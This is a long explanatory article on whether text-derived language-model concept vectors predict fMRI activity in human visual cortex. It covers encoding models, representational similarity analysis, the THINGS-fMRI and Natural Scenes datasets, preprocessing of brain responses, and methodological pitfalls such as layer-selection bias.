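# Testing whether language-model concept vectors predict activity in visual cortex

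## The question, the method and the parts of visual cortex

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next word of a text. It turns words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and neuroscientists have found that vectors computed from text can predict some of the activity in a human brain. In one form of the experiment, people look at photographs of objects while a scanner records activity in their visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes visual information. Researchers then try to predict that activity from vectors that a model computed from words, one for each object. The question is whether vectors computed from text alone can predict how a brain responds to a picture the model never received.

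In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for 720 everyday objects with Meta's language model LLaMA3-70B and used them to predict the brain responses of three people. LLaMA3-70B learned only from text, whereas models such as CLIP learn from pictures and captions together. If a CLIP vector predicts activity in visual cortex, the reason may be what CLIP learned from the pictures.

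People who study language models care about the result because they disagree about whether such models have concepts at all. Some argue that a model trained only to predict words learns only statistical associations between word forms, because a real concept must be linked to things in the world through perception and action, which is called grounding. They point to errors that no person would make and to answers that change when the wording changes slightly. Others reply that poor performance does not prove a lack of underlying competence, and that nobody has settled how much grounding a concept needs. On one philosophical view, conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking, and text could convey much of that.

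Behaviour alone is weak evidence here, since a model could answer questions about hammers correctly on either account. Brain recordings offer separate evidence. If vectors derived from text predict the visual responses of people who have seen and held hammers, the model's arrangement of concepts has something in common with theirs. Xu and colleagues conclude roughly this, and also make the stronger claim that human-like conceptual representations can emerge from language prediction without real-world grounding. How far predicting brain activity supports either claim depends on what the scanner measures and how the test works.

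### What fMRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, they use more oxygen, but the increased blood flow brings in even more than they use. Haemoglobin without oxygen distorts the magnetic field around it and weakens the scanner's signal, so the signal rises when oxygenated blood flows in. Researchers call this the BOLD signal, for "blood-oxygen-level dependent".

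The fMRI signal is slow and faint. According to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, the response to a brief event peaks after about 5 to 6 seconds and returns to baseline after 12 to 15 seconds. The signal changes by up to 5% in primary visual cortex and usually by around 0.5% to 1.5% elsewhere, which is small compared with the noise.

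The scanner divides the brain into small cubes of tissue called voxels and records one number for each voxel in every image. Xu and colleagues used recordings from *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), in which voxels measure 2 mm on each side and the scanner took a new image of the whole brain every 1.5 seconds. A voxel of this size contains a great many neurons, so two quite different patterns of firing inside it can produce the same number, and no later analysis can distinguish them.

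Hebart and colleagues showed each photograph for half a second and started a new one every 4.5 seconds, before the response to the previous one had peaked. To separate the overlapping responses, researchers model a voxel's signal over time as a sum of responses, one per photograph, and estimate the size of each. This response estimate is often called a beta. The rest of the analysis uses this single number for each voxel and photograph instead of the signal over time.

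### Encoding, decoding and representational similarity

An encoding model predicts a voxel's response from a description of the stimulus. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, illustrate this with a 2008 experiment in which people looked at greyscale photographs of natural scenes. The experimenters measured how strongly each of a large set of Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches that differ in position, orientation and fineness, was present in each photograph. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each measurement contributed to each voxel's response. The fitted models predicted responses to new photographs with an accuracy nobody had reached before.

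With a concept vector in place of the wavelets, the model has the same form. For voxel *v* and concept *c*,

$$\hat{y}_{v,c} = b_v + \sum_i w_{v,i}\, h_{c,i}$$

where the *h* values are the numbers in the vector for the concept, the *w* values are that voxel's weights and *b* is a constant. All voxels share the same vectors, and only the weights and the constant differ from voxel to voxel.

Naselaris and colleagues treat a set of features as a hypothesis about what a brain region represents. If the hypothesis is right, a weighted sum of the features should predict the region's responses to stimuli not used in the fitting. They restrict the mapping to a weighted sum because a more flexible one could construct useful features of its own, and its success would then be weak evidence about the features the researchers supplied.

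A computer can calculate the wavelet description from the photograph itself, but a person has to identify the object as a hammer before the language model can supply a concept vector. The model derives that vector from words about hammers, not from the photograph. Every photograph of a hammer therefore gets the same vector, and the encoding model cannot predict any difference between the responses to two of them.

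Decoding is the reverse of encoding: it predicts the stimulus from brain activity. A typical decoder uses the pattern of responses across many voxels to predict whether the person was looking at a bird, a chair or a teapot. If it succeeds, the region carries information about the category. Naselaris and colleagues prefer to begin with encoding because an encoding model can in principle describe everything a region does, while a decoding model describes only part of it. It is also easy to derive a good decoder from an encoding model, but much harder to do the reverse.

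Representational similarity analysis (RSA), described in *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013), fits no weights. The researcher takes the pattern of activity that each object evokes in a region and computes the dissimilarity between the patterns for every pair of objects, often as one minus their correlation. With 720 objects, there are 258,840 pairs. The researcher then does the same with the language model's vectors and correlates the two sets of dissimilarities. The correlation is higher if hammer and saw are close together and hammer and rabbit are far apart in both sets.

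Because RSA compares only dissimilarities, it needs no mapping between voxels and the numbers in a vector, and it works equally well for comparing two people or two species. However, basic RSA does not reweight the numbers in a vector, whereas an encoding model can give most of them weights near zero and rely on the few that help. A vector with a little relevant information and a lot of irrelevant information could therefore do well in an encoding test and badly in RSA. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, however, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) found similar networks of brain regions with both methods, using recordings from eight people viewing natural scenes and vectors of the scenes' captions.

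### The test, step by step

Take the concept "hammer". The encoding test then goes as follows.

1. The researchers give the language model a short definition of a hammer and record the numbers inside the model at the point where it is about to produce the word. This list is the concept vector.
2. They show a person several photographs of hammers in the scanner, estimate each voxel's response to each photograph, and average the estimates. Each voxel now has one number for "hammer".
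3. They set "hammer" aside, along with a batch of other concepts, and fit the weights for each voxel on the concepts that remain.
4. They put the vector for "hammer" into the fitted model and get a predicted response for every voxel. Once every concept has had its turn in the held-out batch, they correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones, voxel by voxel.
5. They estimate how well any model could have done on each voxel, given the noise in its measurements, and compare the results across participants.
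6. They map the scores onto the cortex, and repeat the fit with rival descriptions of the same objects to find out what the language vectors add.

The third step matters because a vector from a large model contains thousands of numbers, while the experiment has only hundreds of concepts. A linear model can therefore match the responses it was fitted to almost perfectly even if the vectors are meaningless, so only its predictions for held-out concepts count as evidence.

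### The route through visual cortex

Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and reach the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex. Each neuron in V1 responds to a small part of the visual field, called its receptive field, and many respond best to an edge at a particular angle. V1 is laid out like a map, so neighbouring points in the image activate neighbouring points on the cortex. V2 and V3 come next and keep the same layout. Together, V1, V2 and V3 make up early visual cortex.

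Responses further along the visual cortex depend less on local detail and more on how things look to the viewer. For example, in an fMRI study that Kriegeskorte and Kievit review, activity in V1 was enough to tell colours apart, but the similarities between activity patterns followed the similarities people perceive between the colours only in V4.

Beyond V4, researchers define areas by comparing responses to different kinds of images. The lateral occipital complex is the region that responds more to everyday objects than to scrambled versions of them (Vlcek, Fajnerova and colleagues, 2020, *Mapping the Scene and Object Processing Networks by Intracranial EEG*). For faces and bodies, *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex* compares the response to each category with the average response to all the others and marks the patches where the difference exceeds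 a threshold.

| Area | Where it lies | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| V1, V2, V3 | Back of the occipital lobe | Local edges, contrast and position in the visual field |
| V4 | Underside of the occipital lobe | Colour and more complex patterns |
| Lateral occipital complex (LOC) | Side of the occipital lobe, reaching into the temporal lobe | Objects more than scrambled objects |
| Occipital face area (OFA) | Inferior occipital gyrus | Faces |
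| Fusiform face area (FFA) | Fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe | Faces |
| Extrastriate body area (EBA) | Side of the brain, around an area that responds to motion | Bodies and body parts |
| Parahippocampal place area (PPA) | Along the collateral sulcus, on the underside of the brain | Scenes, houses, rooms and landmarks |
| Occipital place area (OPA) | Near the transverse occipital sulcus | Scenes |
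| Medial place area (MPA), also called the retrosplenial complex | Inner surface of the parietal lobe | Scenes |

*Scene-Selectivity and Retinotopy in Medial Parietal Cortex* reports a suggestion that the three place areas have different roles: OPA handles the visual layout of scenes, PPA handles landmarks, and the medial area is more involved in spatial memory and navigation.

Selectivity is a matter of degree. A photograph of a hammer produces a response in FFA, though a smaller one than a face does, and an encoding model has to predict that response too. The position of each area varies from person to person, so Hebart and colleagues ran separate scans on each participant. They used pictures of faces, body parts, scenes, words and objects to find the category-selective areas, and other scans to trace the borders of the early visual areas.

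This layout gives some reason to expect that vectors from text will work better in the later areas, because the word "hammer" does not determine where the edges fall in a particular photograph. An earlier comparison, which Naselaris and colleagues summarise, supports this expectation. The researchers fitted two models to the 2008 scene recordings, one with the wavelets and one with only a category label for each scene. Both predicted voxel activity equally well overall, but the wavelet model did well in early visual areas and the label model at higher stages. It is therefore surprising that Xu and colleagues found significant predictions even in V1.

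### From word counts to large language models

The first well-known experiment of this kind predates modern language models. In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008) scanned nine people as they viewed 60 nouns, each shown with a picture of the object. They described each noun by how often it occurred with each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "ride", in a trillion-word collection of text. "Celery", for example, scored 0.84 for "eat". A linear model then predicted the activity of each voxel from the noun's 25 scores.

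To test it, they fitted the model on 58 nouns, predicted the brain images for the two nouns left out, and checked whether the model could match each prediction to the correct real image. Guessing would succeed half the time. Accuracy averaged 77% across the nine participants. It fell to 70% when the fitting included no nouns from the same categories as the two test nouns, and to 62% when both test nouns belonged to one category, as with celery and corn. So the model captured differences between categories much better than differences within a category.

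The choice of verbs also mattered. Mitchell and colleagues replaced the verbs with 115 different sets of 25 randomly chosen words, which averaged 60% accuracy, with the best set reaching 68%. They took their own list's higher accuracy as support for the idea that the brain represents objects partly through sensing and acting. But every noun was shown with a picture, so the experiment cannot separate the brain's response to a word's meaning from its response to the image, and some of the best-predicted voxels were in the occipital lobe.

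Over the next few years, researchers moved to richer stimuli and features. Güçlü and van Gerven (2015), in *Semantic vector space models predict neural responses to complex visual stimuli*, reused the 2008 scene photographs and one participant's recordings. An annotator labelled each photograph with the first word that came to mind, and the researchers looked up that word's vector in word2vec, which learns word vectors by predicting nearby words. These vectors predicted responses in the later visual areas better than the wavelets did.

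The test photographs were not used to fit the model, but 73 of the 81 labels in the test set also appeared in the training set. For those labels, the model was fitted to brain responses paired with the same vector, so it could do well by reproducing the typical response to each label. Testing on concepts left out of the fitting, as Mitchell and colleagues did with their 60 nouns, is harder and is a better check on whether the predictions depend on the arrangement of the vectors.

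Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of context. Later models compute a vector for a whole passage. Doerig and colleagues used a text-only sentence model to turn captions into vectors, which could therefore represent what was happening in a scene and how its parts were related. Xu and colleagues still studied single objects, but they derived each vector from a definition and tested their predictions on concepts they had not used to fit the linear model.

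## Turning text into a vector for each concept

### Kinds of text vector

The simplest option is a static word embedding such as word2vec, a table that holds one fixed vector for each word. GloVe builds a similar table from counts of how often words occur together. FastText also learns from fragments of words, so it can supply vectors for words and phrases that the other two lack. With any of the three, a researcher can look up "hammer" and get a few hundred numbers without writing a prompt or choosing a model layer.

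Word2vec has only one vector per spelling, so its vector for "bat" mixes the animal with the baseball bat, although a photograph usually shows only one of them. DeConf combines word2vec with WordNet, a database that lists the separate meanings of English words, to give each meaning its own vector. These vectors suit the THINGS database, the source of the 720 concepts used in the scans, because THINGS links each of its 1,854 concepts to a meaning in WordNet.

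A large language model computes new vectors for every text it receives. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector called its hidden state, and each new layer adds information from earlier tokens. The hidden state of a description's last token can therefore reflect the whole description. But the researcher has to choose a model, a prompt, a token and a layer, and each choice changes the vector.

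Sentence embedding models turn a whole sentence into one vector. Developers usually build them by training a language model further so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. This makes the models a natural choice for captions.

### From a definition to a vector

Xu and colleagues obtained their vectors with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model receives a definition, such as that of "hammer", and has to produce the word. Several of the same researchers had introduced the task as a test of language models in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), where a model's score on it predicted its performance on commonsense reasoning.

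1. Take the definitions of the THINGS concepts and set aside a random fifth of the concepts as a pool of examples.
2. Draw 24 concepts from the pool and write each one as a definition, an arrow and a word, as in "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ moon".
3. Add the definition of a hammer and another arrow, with no word after it.
4. Run LLaMA3-70B on this text and record the hidden state at the last arrow, in the penultimate layer. This is the concept vector.
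5. Repeat with other random draws of examples, for five runs in all, so that the results do not depend on one set.

The examples are necessary because the researchers used the base version of LLaMA3-70B, which was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Given only a definition, the model might add another sentence to it. The 24 pairs make it very likely that a name comes next, without changing the model's weights.

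The model computes the word from the hidden state at the last arrow, so that state has to contain enough information to distinguish "hammer" from anything else the definition might have described.

The definition also removes the ambiguity of "bat". A definition that mentions a flying mammal leads to a different vector than a definition that mentions hitting a ball, although the model should answer "bat" both times. Conversely, differently worded definitions of the moon should lead to similar vectors.

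### Checking the vectors against human judgements

With one example in the prompt, LLaMA3-70B produced the expected word, or a synonym listed in THINGS, for 79.51% of the definitions. It reached 89.45% with 24 examples, and further examples added little.

Some of this accuracy could come from memorization, because WordNet's definitions are online and the model's training data probably included many of them alongside the words they define. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 write new definitions of the same concepts, and accuracy fell only to 83.00%. When they shuffled all the words in each original definition, the model still produced the correct term 77.52% of the time. Its accuracy evidently depends more on which words a definition contains than on their order.

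Another experiment tested whether the model copies from the prompt. The researchers included the target definition among the examples but paired it with a wrong answer, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, the model moved towards the right word, even though the wrong answer was still in the prompt.

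They then used RSA to compare sets of vectors and test whether the vectors depend on which examples are in the prompt. The similarities between concepts obtained with one example had a correlation of 0.800 with those obtained with 120. With 24 examples the correlation was 0.970, so they used 24 for the brain test. This shows that the arrangement of the concepts is stable, but it could still differ from the human one.

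The researchers compared the vectors with judgements people had made about THINGS photographs. Each person saw three objects and picked the odd one out. For the vectors, the researchers found the most similar pair and counted the remaining object as the model's choice. With 48 examples, the model agreed with people 52.41% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree with one another, no method could exceed about 67.67%. The model's score is a little over halfway from chance to that maximum.

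| Vectors | Odd-one-out choices | Correlation with similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | Objects assigned to the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 43.49% | 0.464 | 77.86% |
| DeConf | 49.71% | 0.513 | 85.13% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 52.41% | 0.776 | 90.64% |

On the odd-one-out task, DeConf's gain over FastText is larger than LLaMA3-70B's gain over DeConf. Part of DeConf's gain may come from having a separate vector for each meaning of a word, though DeConf also contains other knowledge from WordNet. The language model's advantage is much larger on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity. The raters had to ignore association, such as that between coffee and a cup, which go together but are not alike. On a separate set of association ratings, FastText did about as well as LLaMA3-70B, with correlations of 0.753 and 0.755. Static vectors thus capture association, and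 the language model adds information about similarity.

### Vectors for captions

Doerig and colleagues needed vectors for whole scenes. Their photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and five people had written a caption for each photograph. The researchers used MPNet, a sentence embedding model, to turn each caption into a vector of 768 numbers, then averaged the five vectors to even out differences in what the writers chose to mention.

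They report that one caption per photograph gave similar results. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used the same brain recordings but found that averaging helped. A single COCO caption predicted brain responses less well than a single machine-written caption, and averaging the five COCO captions removed the difference. The COCO captions are only about 11 words long, and the researchers suspect that hurried online workers wrote some of them carelessly.

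Unlike a concept vector, a caption vector changes with the picture. To see what follows from this, write a voxel's response to photograph *j* of concept *c* as

$$r_{c,j} = m_c + d_{c,j}$$

where *m* is the voxel's average response to photographs of that concept and *d* is the amount by which this photograph departs from the average. A concept vector contains nothing about *j*, so the best it can do is predict *m*. Xu and colleagues fitted their model to averages over about a dozen photographs per concept, which removes most of *d* before the test begins. Whatever the photographs of a concept have in common stays in the average. If most hammers in the set are long and thin, for example, a concept vector could predict the effect of that shape.

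A caption vector can also predict part of *d*. For example, one caption might describe a hammer on a workbench and another a man swinging a hammer at a fence, and the second picture should produce more activity in areas that respond to bodies. But two pictures with the same captions get the same vector. Doerig and colleagues note that the vectors lack object positions when the captions do not mention them, and the same applies to lighting, viewing angle and anything else the captions omit.

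Caption vectors can therefore account for more of what a person sees, but it is harder to tell whether a successful prediction depends on the hammer, the man, the action or the fence. Word order seems to matter little, since MPNet's vectors for scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with those for the originals. Concept vectors omit the details of each picture and test only how the brain's responses to different kinds of object are arranged.

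### How visual information gets into text

LLaMA3-70B and MPNet process only text, but text, including the definitions of concepts, contains a good deal of information about how things look. WordNet defines a lemon as a yellow, oval fruit, and one of Xu and colleagues' example descriptions of the moon describes it as round and glowing. A vector computed from such a definition can encode colour and shape directly.

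More of this information comes from the trillions of words the model learned from, which were written mostly by sighted people. To measure how much of it reaches the vectors, Xu and colleagues used a description of the THINGS objects built from 4.1 million odd-one-out choices. The description scores each object on 66 dimensions, which people have labelled with terms such as "animal-related", "food-related" and "red". The researchers used the LLaMA3-70B vectors to predict these scores for objects left out of the fitting, and the predictions were better than chance on every dimension. They were most accurate for kinds of object and their functions, less accurate for shape and texture, and least accurate for colour.

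The errors on the odd-one-out task follow the same pattern. The model failed most often on seven dimensions, all of them colours: yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand and white. If a person groups a lemon with a yellow raincoat because both are yellow, the language vectors will probably group it with another fruit. Xu and colleagues compare this with studies of people blind from birth, who learn how things look largely by inference and whose knowledge of colour differs from sighted people's.

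The vectors capture visual knowledge better when people often put it into words. In a further test, the researchers used the vectors to rank members of a category on a scale, such as animals by size or speed. Across 52 combinations of category and scale, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.817.

Captions are a more direct source of visual information because they are written from the picture itself. How much visual detail they include depends on the writer. For one photograph used by Bavaresco and colleagues, the COCO caption is "A train coming down the tracks in the country". The caption generated by Molmo, a model that takes images as input, mentions a black locomotive with a yellow front, blue tanker cars, rusty tracks, green hills and a cloudy sky. The researchers turned both captions into vectors with text-only models. The longer, more visual captions usually predicted brain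 responses better. Fluency seemed to matter too, since one set of machine captions was as short as the human ones and still did slightly better.

Doerig and colleagues used a version of MPNet that its developers had tuned to give similar vectors to different captions of the same COCO photograph. For example, if "a man riding a wave" and "a surfer in the ocean" describe the same photograph, the tuning brings their vectors together. MPNet takes only text as input, but the photographs determined which captions the tuning treated as equivalent, so images influenced its vectors more than those of LLaMA3-70B. The photographs in the brain experiment also come from COCO, so the tuning may have included some of their captions. Doerig and colleagues found that other sentence models performed about as well as MPNet, which suggests that their result does not depend on this particular model.

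### Choosing the prompt, the layer and the model

A language model can produce a vector for "hammer" from the word alone, from a question about its meaning, or from sentences that contain it. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared these methods in ten models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In each layer, they tested how well the vectors predicted 58 word properties, such as concreteness and pleasantness, most of them drawn from human ratings or reaction times. The word alone did worst, the question "What is the meaning of the word…?" did better, and an average over 50 sentences did best. Changing the method made about as much difference as changing the model.

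Tikhomirova and Wulff also found that the last layer was never the best one. In models that predict the next word, as LLaMA3-70B does, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the final fifth of the stack. This does not necessarily count against the penultimate layer, which Xu and colleagues used, because the two studies took the hidden state at different points. Tikhomirova and Wulff took it at the word itself, where the model is about to predict whatever follows. At the arrow in the reverse dictionary, the model is about to predict the concept's name, so the late layers probably retain information about the concept.

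A follow-up study supports the choice. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the reverse dictionary task through the layers of Llama-3.1 70B. The vectors changed quickly up to about layers 36 to 40. After that, the researchers could isolate a set of directions in which the similarities between concepts stayed almost the same from layer to layer. The penultimate layer should therefore preserve much the same arrangement of concepts as the middle layers. By altering the hidden states along these directions, the researchers also showed that the model uses them to choose its answer.

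Trying every layer and keeping the one that best predicts the brain inflates the score. Suppose each of a model's 30 layers has a true correlation of 0.30, and noise shifts each measured correlation by about 0.03. If the noise were independent from layer to layer, the best of the 30 measured correlations would average about 0.36. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real inflation is smaller, but the bias is always upward. It also favours models with more layers, because they have more chances to get a high score by luck.

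Bavaresco and colleagues report each voxel's correlation from the layer that predicted it best on the test images, so their scores are probably somewhat too high. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, avoid this problem in a study of vision models by choosing layers before using the test images. They compare the layers by cross-validation within the training images, repeatedly fitting on one part of them and scoring on the rest, and pick the layer with the best average across participants for each brain region. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem more simply by using the penultimate layer for every voxel, though they may miss a better layer.

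Researchers need access to the hidden states, so they can only use models with public weights. Xu and colleagues tried 67 such models. Those that found more than 70% of the words arranged the concepts in similar ways, while the weaker ones differed from one another. The exact model may therefore matter little once it is good enough at the task. LLaMA3-70B dates from 2024, and the follow-up repeated the reverse dictionary task with newer models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Llama-3.1 70B found 74.56% of the words with one example and 87.95% with 24, close to the earlier result.

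Bavaresco and colleagues tested newer text-only models on brain recordings, though with captions instead of definitions. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, which were tuned to represent the meaning of whole texts, predicted responses better than GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, which were trained primarily to predict the next word. An embedding model might therefore also do better than LLaMA3-70B on the THINGS recordings. The comparison does not settle this, because the researchers took Llama's hidden state at the end of a plain caption, without examples or an arrow to prompt it for a name.

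## Preparing the brain responses to object images

The test also requires one number for each voxel's measured response to each concept. The quality of these numbers depends on which pictures people saw, how often they saw them, what task they did, and how well the researchers separated each response from the noise.

### Three datasets

THINGS-fMRI is the scanner part of Hebart and colleagues' collection. Three people each completed 12 main sessions in a scanner with a magnetic field strength of 3 tesla (3T). Stronger magnets give a clearer signal. The researchers planned to scan a fourth person but ran out of time after repeated technical problems. They chose 720 of the 1,854 THINGS concepts and took 12 photographs of each, 8,640 in all. Each session included a different photograph of every concept, so participants saw a new hammer each time. Another 100 photographs appeared in all 12 sessions.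 Researchers can use these repeats to measure how much the response to the same picture varies through noise alone.

The Natural Scenes Dataset, which Doerig and colleagues used, has more people and a stronger magnet. For *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Allen, St-Yves and colleagues (2022) screened 14 people and invited the eight who produced the best data. Each was to see 10,000 scenes three times over 40 sessions, with 1,000 of the scenes shared by everyone. Absences and the closure of the 7T scanner stopped four people after 30 to 32 sessions. Each person saw between 9,209 and 10,000 scenes, but all eight saw only 515 of the shared scenes three times. Some researchers therefore use data from only the four people who finished, as in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*.

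Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics*, tested whether the brain's response to an object reflects the surroundings in which people usually find it. To remove the surroundings, they cut 810 objects out of photographs, 10 for each of 81 categories, and put them on meaningless textured backgrounds. Four people viewed the pictures in a 3T scanner, in quick blocks of five from the same category. The full schedule had 120 showings per category, compared with 12 per concept in THINGS-fMRI.

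### What participants did in the scanner

In THINGS-fMRI, participants kept their eyes on a cross in the middle of the screen and pressed a button whenever they saw an unrecognisable object. The researchers made these objects with BigGAN, an image generator, by blending the codes it uses for different images. About one picture in nine showed such an object. The task required participants to look at every object, but not to name, sort or remember it. Bonner and Epstein used a similar task, in which participants watched for warped objects.

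The choice of task matters because people attend to whatever the task requires. If participants had to judge whether each object was alive, they would attend to that distinction, and their brain responses to animals and tools might become more different. Language vectors also separate animals from tools, so the task itself could improve their scores. Allen and colleagues mention animacy judgements as an example of a task biased towards particular content. They used a memory task instead, in which participants said whether they had seen each scene before, in that session or any earlier one.

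A voxel's response to a scene may depend partly on whether the person remembers it. When Allen and colleagues compared scenes that people correctly recognised with scenes they correctly called new, the responses of several participants differed significantly across nearly the entire cortex. With tens of thousands of trials, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and the researchers say that the size of the effects needs careful study. Averaging the responses to the three showings makes the scenes more comparable, since each has then been new once and old twice, but it would not remove the effect of any words that people silently used to memorise a scene.

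### From the scanner signal to a response estimate

If a participant's head moves by 2 mm, a voxel in THINGS-fMRI records the tissue that its neighbour recorded a moment earlier. Hebart and colleagues therefore gave each participant a custom head cast, which kept the average movement between successive brain images below 0.2 mm. They then used the program fMRIPrep to shift and rotate the brain images into alignment. The program also corrected for distortions in the magnetic field and for the scanner recording each slice of the brain at a slightly different time.

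Bonner and Epstein also warped each person's brain images to a standard template and blurred them with a filter 6 mm wide. This makes it easier to average results across people, but it mixes the signals of neighbouring voxels.

Heartbeat, breathing and the scanner also change the signal. To find these changes, Hebart and colleagues used independent component analysis, which splits a recording into components, each with its own brain map and time course. Two raters labelled 2,472 of the more than 20,000 components by hand. Noise components tended to lie at the edge of the brain or to fluctuate quickly, so the researchers wrote a rule based on those two features. The rule kept 98% of the components that the raters had labelled as signal, but identified only 61% or 69% of the noise components, depending on the rater. The researchers then removed the noise components' fluctuations from every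 voxel, along with slow drifts.

The next step is to separate the responses to successive photographs. The researchers model the cleaned signal of voxel *v* at time *t* as

$$y_v(t) = \sum_j \beta_{v,j}\, k_v(t - t_j) + e_v(t)$$

where photograph *j* appears at time *t<sub>j</sub>*, *k* is the shape of the voxel's response to a brief event, *e* is the remaining noise, and *β* is the response estimate.

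The shape *k* differs from voxel to voxel. Assuming the standard shape would make a response that peaks a second late look too small, so Hebart and colleagues tried 20 shapes for each voxel and kept the one that fitted best.

The overlap between responses is harder to deal with, because the signal at any moment is a mixture of responses to about three photographs. If the estimate for one photograph goes up and the estimate for the next goes down, the predicted signal hardly changes, so a little noise can push the two estimates far apart. Hebart and colleagues limited this problem with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large estimates. They used the 100 repeated photographs to choose the strength of the penalty for each voxel, picking the strength at which the average responses from 11 sessions came closest to the responses in the twelfth. Since the penalty also shrinks the estimates,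 they scaled them back up afterwards.

Allen and colleagues measured how much such methods help by estimating the responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset three times. They first used one standard response shape for all voxels, then fitted the shape to each voxel, and finally added noise removal and ridge regression. The responses to repeated scenes became much more consistent at each step. The same three techniques are now available as a toolbox, and *Improving the accuracy of single-trial fMRI response estimates using GLMsingle* reports a substantial gain in a second dataset of scenes and objects. None of these steps uses the language vectors, so the cleaning is not tuned to improve their predictions.

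When a scene is shown several times, researchers usually combine the responses. For example, *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* rescales each voxel's estimates within each run (a few minutes of continuous scanning) to a common mean and spread, then averages them across showings. Without the rescaling, if a voxel's signal was unusually strong on one day, that day's showings would count too much in the voxel's average.

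### Marking the areas

Researchers need each person's borders for areas such as FFA and PPA to interpret an encoding model's results, though they can fit the model to a voxel without knowing which area it belongs to. They find these borders with localiser scans. THINGS-fMRI included six localiser runs of about four and a half minutes for the category-selective areas and four to six longer runs for the early visual areas. The researchers found a face-selective patch in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove on the side of the brain, in only two of the three participants.

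Bonner and Epstein started from group-level zones based on scans of 42 people. For most areas, they then took the 50 voxels in each hemisphere with the strongest preference in the participant's own localiser scans. In the scene areas, for instance, they chose voxels that responded more to scenes than to objects. Because the localiser scans were separate, the choice of voxels did not depend on how well the language vectors predicted their activity.

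### Averaging over a concept's photographs

After these steps there is one estimate per voxel and photograph, which Xu and colleagues averaged over each concept's photographs. With measurement noise *e* added to the earlier expression for a single response, the average over *n* photographs is

$$\bar r_c = m_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(d_{c,j} + e_{c,j}\right)$$

where *m* is the response typical of the concept and *d* is the effect of what is peculiar to one photograph. If these peculiarities and the noise are independent from photograph to photograph, the variance of the second term is

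$$\frac{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n}$$

Averaging over 12 photographs reduces the typical size of the noise to about 29% of its size for one photograph. In THINGS-fMRI, the 12 photographs come from 12 different sessions and appear in random order, so a participant's tiredness on one day, or a trace of the response to the previous picture, affects only one of the 12 measurements.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a voxel's responses have a variance of 1 from differences between concepts, 9 from differences between photographs of the same concept, and 10 from measurement noise. A model that predicted every *m* perfectly would explain 5% of the variance in single responses. The same model would explain about 39% of the variance in the averages. A model can therefore score well on averaged responses while explaining only a small part of the variance in a voxel's single responses.

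Averaging over more photographs of a concept does not remove the effects of features that most of them share. Most lemons are yellow, so adding a thousand more lemon photographs would leave the effect of yellow in the average. The effects of an object's usual shape and background also remain. Buses tend to appear on streets and sofas in living rooms, and the place areas respond to streets and rooms.

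*Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (Contier, Baker and Hebart, 2024) reports signs of such background effects in the same recordings. The study described the photographs with the 66 dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices. Dimensions such as "house/furnishing-related" and "outdoors" were associated with responses in the place areas, which the paper attributes to the natural scenes behind the objects. If a language vector predicts PPA's response to "sofa", that may be because the photographs show a living room behind the sofa.

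The original 66 scores are the same for every photograph of a hammer, so Contier and colleagues also trained a version of CLIP to estimate separate scores for each photograph. The separate scores improved the predictions of brain responses for all 66 dimensions. Responses to individual photographs thus contain information, related to how people judge objects, that a single description per concept misses. A test on concept averages cannot show, for example, whether a voxel responds differently to a claw hammer and a mallet-like one, or to the same hammer seen from the side and from the end.

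### Choosing the pictures

Showing objects in isolation solves the problem of the background. Bonner and Epstein also tried to weaken the link between meaning and simple visual features. They used AlexNet, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs, as a stand-in for the early and middle stages of vision. They replaced the textured backgrounds one at a time, keeping a new one only if it made AlexNet's similarities between categories less like those in the vectors they were testing, one set of which came from word2vec. They stopped shortly after the highest correlation fell below 0.05. Pairs of categories with similar word vectors were then hardly more likely than other pairs to produce similar responses in AlexNet.

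But the objects kept their shapes, and a person can pick out a chair from a textured background even if the texture changes AlexNet's activity. Bonner and Epstein point out that objects of similar kinds tend to have similar shapes. Their success with word2vec in object-selective areas could therefore come from shape as well as from more abstract meaning. The set also has only 81 categories, including parts of scenes such as mountains and roads.

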